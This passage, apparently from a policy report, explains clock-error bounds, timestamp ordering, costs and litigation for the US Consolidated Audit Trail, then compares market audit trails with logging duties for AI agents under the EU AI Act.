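| Two US exchanges | 0.2 milliseconds |
| A US exchange and a US broker | 50.1 milliseconds |
| Two US brokers | 100 milliseconds |
| Two US firms, both events handled manually | 2 seconds |
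| Two fast firms under the EU draft | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Two slower firms under the EU draft | 2 milliseconds |

These are worst cases, and many firms probably keep better time than the rules require. But an investigator can assume a smaller error only with evidence of how accurate the clocks were that day.

### Three orders within a fraction of a second

Suppose three brokers each receive an order just after 10:00:00, and each broker's clock may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds.

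| Broker | Recorded time after 10:00:00 | Possible true time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 ms | −30 to 70 ms |
| B | 60 ms | 10 to 110 ms |
| C | 130 ms | 80 to 180 ms |

A's and B's timestamps are 40 milliseconds apart, and their possible times overlap, so either broker could have received its order first. B's and C's possible times also overlap, so their order is uncertain too. But A must have received its order before C did, because A's latest possible time is 70 milliseconds and C's earliest is 80.

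Three of the six possible sequences fit the records: A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. The records therefore give what mathematicians call a partial order, in which only some pairs have a known sequence. The investigator can't treat events as simultaneous whenever their times overlap, because that would make A simultaneous with B, and B with C, even though A definitely came before C.

Links can settle some of the remaining pairs. Suppose A sent its order on to an exchange, which recorded its arrival at 8 milliseconds. The exchange's clock is accurate to 0.1 milliseconds, so A must have had the order by 8.1 milliseconds. B can't have received its order before 10 milliseconds, so A was first. (A's clock must have been at least 11.9 milliseconds fast, which the rules allow.)

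### Speech on the trading floor

Some trading still takes place by voice. Brokers announce orders on exchange floors, and market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, call out prices. The exchanges asked the SEC to exclude these announcements from the audit trail permanently. In June 2025 the SEC excluded them only until 31 July 2030, saying the exchanges had not shown that a permanent exception was justified.

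This leaves a hidden channel, because a trader may hear a price on the floor and send an electronic order in response. The audit trail then includes the order but not the announcement that prompted it. Exchange rules require brokers to enter certain floor orders into electronic systems, so some of the missing information is still recorded.

### Costs, lawsuits and the 2026 proposal

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some storage requirements and linking deadlines, the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million.

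Much of the increase came from the volume of data. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2026 budget is about one dollar per million events. That figure doesn't include what exchanges and brokers spend preparing their reports.

The industry has fought over who should pay for the system. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's method of dividing the costs as arbitrary and capricious, but left the system intact (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). In March 2026 the SEC approved a new method, under which brokers can't be billed after March 2028. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that method too, and in May the trade group SIFMA asked to support them in court (*Motion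 for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026). A separate class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to order the system at all.

To protect privacy, a January 2026 amendment also removed the requirement that the system collect customers' names and addresses. The system still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is.

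Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported that the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 on 20 November 2026. Firms would still send substantially the same data to a common record, but the SEC would own and run the system with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Most of the firms' clocks would have to be accurate to within 50 milliseconds, and firms would have to check them before the market opened and again during the day. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

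### Logging duties for AI systems

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Companies that provide or deploy these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The 2024 logging articles deal with each system separately. They don't limit clock errors or require a common sequence across systems. The most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end time of each use. If two vendors' systems handle the same job application, each can keep a complete log of its own work with nothing to connect the two logs.

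The tamper-evident records required by AIMS, the draft standard on agent identity, would not connect separate logs either.

### What agents lack that markets have

The audit trail depends on a known list of participants. In April 2026 there were 27 organisations, comprising the exchanges and FINRA, and every broker that belongs to one of them must follow its rules. By contrast, anyone can start an AI agent, and one agent can start others. A company can require all the agents on its own platform to report, much as an exchange does with its members, but it cannot require a supplier's agents to do so.

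Identifying participants is difficult even in markets. The SEC acknowledges that a foreign customer who uses different identity documents at different brokers may end up with several codes. Identifying agents would be harder, because the same model can run as many separate participants and a participant can switch models.

Agents often use central services, such as a code host, a payment processor or an email provider, which could report what they receive, as exchanges do. Some trading firms want to drop duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges to save money. A second report would be more useful for agents, because the software that runs an agent often writes the only log of what the agent did, and may leave things out.

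Markets also deal with a small set of events, and an investigator knows what it means to cancel an order, whereas a shell command can change almost anything. A standard format for tool calls helps computers read the request but does not determine what the tool will do. Markets are not fully standardised either. The audit trail accepts data in a range of formats and uses computing power to convert it, and the SEC has asked whether everyone should use a common format.

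The chain of order numbers is probably the hardest feature to copy. An order keeps its identity as it moves from firm to firm, so each firm can pass on a number. Software can do the same with an agent's request as it moves between services. But suppose an agent reads a supplier's price, then an email about a discount, then a budget, and then pays an invoice. The payment may depend on all three, but no number passes through the model's reasoning to link the payment to them. The audit trail has the same limit, since it records what happened to an order but not why the trader placed it.

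Clocks would be much less of a problem for agents, which usually take seconds to choose their next call. Clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds could put most of their quick calls in sequence. If two agents at different companies make changes three seconds apart, a clock as accurate as a broker's would be good enough to show which came first. The timestamp would have to come from the service that made the change, not from the agent.
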